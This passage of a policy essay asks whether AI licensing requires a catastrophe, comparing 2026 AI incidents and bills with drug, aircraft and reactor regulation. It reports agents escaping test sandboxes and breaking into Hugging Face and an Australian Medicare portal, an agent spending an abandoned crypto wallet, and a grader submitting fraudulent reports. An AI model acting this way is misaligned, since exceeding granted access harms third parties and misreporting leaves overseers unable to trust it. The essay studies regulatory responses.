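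In September a bill of this kind briefly looked likely. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which "jolted" some lawmakers into action (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were writing a bill they might introduce within a week. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

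Representative Ro Khanna went further and wanted a new federal agency to certify new models, which sounds like a premarket license. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. His bill had much less chance of passing than the ban that British embryo researchers feared in the 1980s, so it put less pressure on anyone to accept licensing.

By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the negotiators had no agreement and that a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. Anthropic may have been partly responsible. It had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to a report by the news service Punchbowl, relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were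 close to*. Anthropic also wanted the bill to make companies disclose their risks publicly.

A confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill leaked in mid-October. It would let the government block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the models and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. A federal judge in Washington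 would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government, which would have had to predict a disaster of a particular size and show that it was close. The FDA can refuse a drug because of inadequate safety evidence, but under the draft such a gap would not by itself have been enough to block a model. The flaws that Anthropic described in June would very probably not have met the threshold either, so Commerce might have had to leave Fable 5 on sale.

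Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, made a similar objection in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). He argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and arguably made dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic replied that the draft followed its June framework but soon promised to revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

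| | Gate before release | Power to block a model | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | None; early access is voluntary | None | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | None | Yes, by an agency or through a court | Incidents, within 15 days |
| Senate talks, September | None reported | Yes | Proof of precautions, if the commerce secretary asks |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | None | Only by a judge, for an imminent risk above the threshold | Evaluators must report imminent risks within 72 hours |

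None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. IAPP had reported that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won. Such a committee could gather the kind of evidence that Kefauver's hearings produced before 1962. A bill to license AI models would still need the signature of a president whose order disclaims licensing, or enough votes to override his veto.

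### China and the European Union

China has come closest to a working pre-release license. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion. The filing is formally a registration, but in practice officials examine the service and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing, so it works much like affirmative approval. Unlike a drug or aircraft review, the assessment deals largely with what a chatbot might say, including politically forbidden content, so a model with the hacking skills of Mythos could pass if it answered political questions acceptably. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

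The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly imposes duties. A developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Anthropic later used. It must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission does not approve the model before release, although it can later order a company to restrict or withdraw it. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, the Act requires an assessment before sale, but those rules do not apply yet, and in most cases the maker will do the assessment itself. This is closer to how American carmakers certify their own cars than to an FDA review. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, so Huber's idea that governments regulate what is new and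 feared explains the Act better than any disaster does.

### Did Mythos work as a near miss?

Mythos Preview was a near miss, as thalidomide was in the United States. It led to the June 2 order, and concern about models of its caliber led the government to restrict Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Within three months, a government that had rejected AI regulation in principle was approving lists of customers.

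Thalidomide led Congress to change the law, but nearly eight months after Anthropic withheld Mythos, no comparable AI bill had passed. The delay is only weak evidence that none will, because the news about thalidomide also had no effect on Congress for months.

The differences between the two cases matter more than their dates. Newspapers could show children injured by thalidomide, whereas the evidence of Mythos's danger was a list of software flaws, which is alarming to specialists but hard to show the public. A federal reviewer had kept thalidomide off the market, but Anthropic held back Mythos on its own, which made it easier to argue that voluntary restraint was enough.

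The drug bill of 1962 also strengthened a licensing requirement that had applied to companies for 24 years. An AI bill would have to create one, and the companies and officials who agreed that the government should sometimes stop a model could not agree on who should decide or how much proof to demand. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now". Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests that someone needs a finished proposal to push through, and the senators did not have one.

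The changes Mythos did produce are also easy to undo. Trump could cancel the June 2 order as quickly as he canceled Biden's, and the Commerce Department withdrew its license requirement with just a letter. The 1962 amendments have lasted more than sixty years because a president could not repeal them without Congress.

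## Is a catastrophe needed for AI licensing, and would one be enough?

Congress required licenses for nuclear reactors without waiting for a catastrophe. It could do the same for AI models, but it probably won't while Trump is president. A catastrophe would make licensing more likely, but it could also lead to a ban, new kinds of lawsuits or a government takeover of AI development. Several AI incidents in 2026 offer some evidence, because they did real but limited damage and governments had time to respond.

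### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves and running whatever programs they needed. Some of them got out of the sealed-off test computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took some private data and login credentials, and also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the damage came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI says its customers' data was safe.

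OpenAI then reviewed its old test records and kept finding more cases. By September 26 it had warned over 100 organizations about misbehaving agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases. Most of them dated from May or June, and OpenAI learned of them months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. Another found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something, reasoning that the owner had more or less abandoned the money.

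The public learned of some cases only because outsiders looked for them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that researchers found on a German programmers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode.

The breach that drew the strongest official response took place on June 19. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get into one Australian health agency's private data, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had identified the breach by August 12 but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from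 the public. Staff first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects "minor". In October, Australia also had to take several government websites offline for urgent repairs after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

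### What the incidents show about the need for a catastrophe

Someone who thinks licensing needs a catastrophe can point to the history of both AI and drugs. Altman asked Congress for an AI licensing agency in May 2023. Since then, the most capable agents have broken into a major AI company and a government health portal, and the United States still doesn't require a license for AI. In the 1930s, drugs had been blinding and killing people for years, but Congress put a license into the food and drug bill only after the elixir deaths, and did so within months.

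The industry's behavior supports the same view. Even Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, wrote a draft that would have allowed this only when a disaster was imminent. Companies that might accept such a power still have a strong reason to resist review of every new model, because they release models so often.

But the break-ins were a poor test of whether Congress would require a license to sell AI models. The agents that got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, mostly on models it was not selling. An agency that checked each model just before its release would not have prevented either break-in. Legislators who wanted to prevent another could more sensibly regulate testing. Congress did much the same in 1962, when it regulated drug trials after Merrell's trial supplies of thalidomide had harmed American babies.

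The incidents also lacked the suddenness of a focusing event, since most of the 19 cases became public months later, a few at a time. The Hugging Face break-in became public within days, but the victim was a company that few voters had heard of, and nobody could photograph the damage.

The small harms in these incidents did not lead to an American AI licensing requirement within about five months. That fits the claim that only a catastrophe would lead to one, but the same would be true if Congress were slow, as it was over thalidomide.

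### How Australia responded

Australia acted more firmly. On July 15, 2026, Albanese announced that the government would replace its voluntary AI guidance with mandatory standards. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* calls this a significant shift, since a government advisory body had recommended against mandatory rules less than a year before. Albanese compared AI's effect on society to that of commercial air travel a century ago and wanted the standards to become law by early 2027, according to CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026). He made the announcement one day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in and two months before his office learned about the Medicare portal.

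The breach therefore did not cause the decision to legislate, but it seems to have changed what the law would contain. On November 10 Albanese announced a new regulator with power to impose heavy penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models would have to let independent experts evaluate their models, keep security controls in place during development and after release, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes these measures as the government's response to the June breach.

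The food and drug bill of the 1930s developed in the same way. A law was already being prepared when a harmful event occurred, and the government added a clause about the specific failure. The 1938 clause required tests because nobody had tested the product, and the new Australian duty is to report because the company had kept quiet for weeks. Officials have also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own AI model. The announced duties do not seem to include getting permission before releasing a model.

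### Getting a license without a catastrophe

The history of other licenses gives some reason to expect that AI licensing could begin without mass deaths first. Congress required licenses for reactors before any commercial one had run, airlines asked for the Air Commerce Act, and British researchers preferred a license to a ban. Similar pressures already exist for AI. Its leading companies have asked for federal rules, officials see it as a matter of national security, and some politicians want to stop its development.

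American voters are not the obstacle to AI licensing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64 percent of adults, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

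Most of this worry probably came before the summer's break-ins. In a Fox News poll from May, 77 percent of registered voters already called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

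It is harder to say what these voters would support. They may want AI under human control without wanting a federal agency to approve each model, and few people outside Washington would notice the difference between a reporting duty and a license. Many also distrust the people who would write the law. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and a CBS News poll found most Americans doubtful that government policy would ensure appropriate use of the technology. Trust matters here because the FDA had just earned a good deal of it when Congress gave the agency new powers in 1938 and 1962. No federal office has yet had a comparable success with AI.

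Some scientists have proposed licensing AI the way drugs are licensed. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, said in a podcast on October 6 that companies should have to satisfy a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) calls this an "FDA-style approval system". According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least that requirement. A week later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter that also asked for AI breaches to be made public.

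Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese report, says Hinton came away from a recent private briefing he gave to a group of American senators slightly more hopeful about politics, though he added that the senators who chose to attend were already worried. He guessed that only a year or two remained to prepare before things got much worse. If he is right, waiting for a catastrophe is a bad plan even if one would lead to licensing. Even after disasters, Congress needed about eight months from the first reports of elixir deaths to pass a simple drug-testing requirement, and two years from the Grand Canyon collision to reorganize aviation oversight.

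His comparison is also better than it first appears, because the FDA reviews a drug before the company first tests it on people, as well as before it goes on sale. Approval only at the point of sale would not have covered the break-ins of 2026. The AI equivalent of that earlier review would be a permit to run a powerful agent in a test that might reach other people's computers.

National security could motivate AI licensing, as it briefly did in June, when the Commerce Department required an export license for two Anthropic models. In 1954, a reactor license let private companies into the race with the Soviet Union, but AI companies are already racing, so the fear of losing to China now works against a license. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason, although leaders of AI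 companies have called for one.

Predictions about Congress are mostly pessimistic. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, by the data scientist Ben Lorica, reviewed the main ideas for regulating AI laboratories on November 2, 2026, the day before Democrats won both houses. Lorica (2026) thought these ideas "may struggle to become law", though he would not be surprised if some became tests of loyalty in the 2028 Democratic primary. He is openly skeptical of new regulation, but his estimate seems reasonable. Until January 2029 a licensing bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and in the fall of 2026 senators could not agree on something weaker. Licensing without a catastrophe is more plausible after that, under a president who had promised it.

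### The debate about warning shots

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". People who worry about AI use the phrase for an accident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. They have argued for years about whether such an accident would do any good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not count on a clear warning. He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave without looking foolish, and that nothing would do the same for AI.

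In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control misbehaving AI, imagined a company that catches its own model trying to escape. He suspected that many people there would explain the behavior away as a quirk and point out that competitors would carry on regardless.

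The Hugging Face break-in was close to his example, and OpenAI reacted better than he feared. It paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Redwood was one of two outside groups that investigated. But the slowdown did not last long, and OpenAI had a new flagship model by mid-October. Lorica also mentions another case, in September, when an internal model exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access.

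Others propose more modest measures that they think governments would adopt. Anna August, who audits AI systems, doubts that any country or company will stop first. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August 2026), she argues instead for three rules: registration of frontier models before deployment, reports of incidents by a legal deadline, and independent audits that cover test environments. Her example is a university chatbot that was supposed to answer questions about the academic calendar but began opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but did not officially document the incident. European law would not have required a report, because the chatbot was not in a high-risk category and had done no harm.

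The evidence so far favors August, since none of the warnings in 2026 led to a lasting licensing requirement. The warnings led one company to pause and Australia to add duties to a law that was already coming. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days of hearing that its safeguards might fail, but it let the model return less than three weeks later.

Thalidomide was a warning shot for Americans too, and it did change the law. But in that case there were photographs of injured children, a bill that could be amended, and an official credited with keeping the drug off the US market. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no regulator stopped them, and OpenAI's own security system raised the alert that exposed them.

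More warnings might help, since Balleisen counts repeated crises among the things that lead to real change, but they might also get people used to the problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogs 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. August reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Barnstorming crashes were about as routine in the early 1920s, and Congress did very little about them.

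### What could go wrong after a catastrophe

If an AI agent shut down the computers of several hospitals and patients died, whether Congress then required a license would depend a good deal on who got the blame. The developer could say that the hospitals were running old software, the hospitals could blame the firm that installed the agent, and that firm could blame the developer. Lorica raises the same difficulty about lawsuits, because it can be hard to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. The crash that killed Senator Cutting led to a similar dispute, and Congress took three years to respond.

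Investigators could settle some of these disputes with the agent's activity logs and a description of the tools it could use, whereas in 1937 a laboratory needed only a bottle of the elixir to identify the poison. However, August finds that most of the organizations she audits keep no records of their systems' misbehavior.

If anyone can download the model, the government can suspend its license, but copies will keep working on private computers, possibly in other countries. Review before release is more valuable in this case because nobody can undo the release. But licensing also looks useless to legislators reacting to a model that has already spread widely. They might instead ban the publication of powerful models or increase the penalties for people who used one to do harm. If the model came from abroad, an American licensing requirement could not have stopped its release.

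Some harms would never look like a catastrophe. AI-assisted fraud might cost people more money in a year than any single disaster, but the losses would be spread in small amounts across victims who didn't know what had happened to them. London's fogs and American car crashes did far more damage than the elixir, but neither led to a premarket license.

A large enough catastrophe could lead to a government monopoly or a ban instead of licensing. After Hiroshima, Congress made nearly all work on atomic energy a government monopoly, and private companies did not get licenses until eight years later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the national security agencies would step in and that the government would have some form of project to build very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected competition with China to prompt this, but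 an attack that killed thousands of people would be an even stronger reason for such a project. Others would want to ban the technology. Lorica objects that a ban on self-improving systems would be hard to enforce without a clear definition, since engineers already use AI to improve their training software.

At the other extreme, Congress could let developers release what they like but make them pay for the damage, for example by requiring insurance. Insurers would struggle to price a risk with almost no history, as they did with aircraft in the early 1920s and reactors in the 1950s. Congress might then, as it did for reactors in 1957, have the government cover the largest losses, which would encourage developers more than it restrained them.

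The AI catastrophe most likely to lead to licensing would resemble the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937. It would kill people within days, involve one model that an American company ran on its own servers, and have a cause that a simple test would have found. Even then, a member of Congress would have to propose licensing before the rest settled on a cheaper remedy.

### AI compared with aircraft, drugs and reactors

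The table compares AI at the end of 2026 with aircraft and nuclear reactors just before Congress required licenses for them, and with drugs before the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster.

| | Aircraft, 1925 | Drugs, 1936 | Reactors, 1954 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use? | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, everywhere | No commercial reactors | Yes, everywhere |
| What leading companies wanted | Licenses, along with federal help | A weaker bill | Secret data and permission to build | Federal rules, but no review of every release |
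| Harm so far | Frequent crashes | Scattered deaths and injuries | None from commercial reactors | Break-ins by test agents, with little reported damage |
| Bills in Congress | Several had failed | One, with no license for drugs | One, with a license | Several drafts, mostly without a review before release |
| Could an examiner test for safety? | Fairly well | Often, with animal tests | Only in part | Only for some dangers |
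| Could the government stop the product? | Yes, by grounding it | Only by finding each bottle | Yes, and it owned the fuel | Yes on a company's servers, hardly at all after a download |

Leading companies in both aviation and AI asked Congress to regulate them, but AI companies have less reason to want a license. The airlines wanted one because it would reassure their passengers and shut out their cheapest competitors. AI companies have plenty of customers without a license, and their cheapest competitors include foreign developers whose models Americans can download. A license would bind those developers much less than it would bind OpenAI or Google.

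Reactors are the best guide to how a license for AI might work. The commission required separate permission to build and to operate, which would suit a product that can do harm before its maker sells it. The government also controlled the fuel. AI has no fuel, but the largest models need enormous numbers of specialized chips, which a government could track more easily than software. The politics differ, however, because licensing reactors did not require taking a product away from millions of users.

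Drug regulation in 1936 is the best parallel for what a catastrophe might add to AI regulation. Congress was then considering a detailed bill that would have let the government act against dangerous products but would not have required approval before sale. It took the elixir deaths for Congress to add a licensing requirement. The AI proposals of 2026 mostly resemble the earlier bill.

This comparison is also imperfect, because any competent chemist could have fed diethylene glycol to a few rats, whereas nobody has a reliable way to test whether an agent will respect the limits it has been given. When OpenAI's agent took the hospital data, an automated grader marked some of its answers correct. On October 6, another of the company's graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. An agency that relied on tests like these could license a dangerous model and make people trust it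 more, as the Aeronautics Branch did with the Fokker plane whose crash killed Knute Rockne.

The 1938 law also exempted every medicine already on sale. A similar exemption for existing AI models would help AI companies little, because they replace their best models every few months and would soon need a license for everything they sold. In that respect they are more like carmakers than drugmakers, and carmakers have never needed premarket licenses in the United States.

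### Writing the clause before the disaster

If a crisis opens a policy window for only a few weeks, as Kingdon's theory suggests, supporters of licensing would benefit from having a clause ready. The senators who negotiated in September 2026 had public attention but no finished text, and their talks stalled. Supporters could settle the difficult questions in advance, such as which models to cover and who may appeal.

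The 1938 case makes this seem less urgent, since Copeland wrote S. 3073 within weeks of the elixir deaths. A good draft did not guarantee a good law either, because Congress passed a weaker rule than he had written. But Copeland's job was easier than drafting a law for AI would be, because the FDA already existed and drug testing was a familiar idea. A licensing law for AI would need an agency, a staff and some agreement about what to test.

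The opposite worry is that a law written in a crisis addresses only the last disaster. Trump's June 2 order, for example, covers only hacking, the danger that Mythos had just revealed. Australia's new rules emphasize late notification, which had embarrassed the government. In 1962 Congress did nearly the reverse, perhaps mistakenly, when it responded to a disaster involving birth defects with a rule about whether drugs work.

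Both problems are smaller if the law sets out the power to refuse a license separately from the list of tests. The 1938 Act required adequate tests without mentioning solvents, so the requirement still suited thalidomide when Merrell applied to sell it. The 1926 Act was broad enough for the Aeronautics Branch to create the type certificate. An AI law could likewise specify who needs permission and who has to prove what, and let the agency change its tests as it learned about new dangers.

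Wording that broad gives officials a lot of freedom, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed how they might use it. The 1926 Act limited that risk by letting a suspension lapse if the government missed its deadline for a hearing. Legislators are more likely to include such protections in a quiet year than in the week after a disaster.

A law passed before a disaster is also more likely to include what the industry wants. After a disaster, few legislators would propose a threshold as high as the one in Anthropic's October draft, so a supporter of strict licensing might reasonably choose to keep a stronger draft ready rather than pass a weak law now.

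Registration and incident reporting are less risky than licensing because few companies would fight them as hard and they would be useful after any kind of disaster. They would also give an agency practice before Congress asked it to approve anything, as the voluntary authority did for British embryo research. If Australia had had such a system in 2026, OpenAI would at least have known whom to contact about the Medicare portal.
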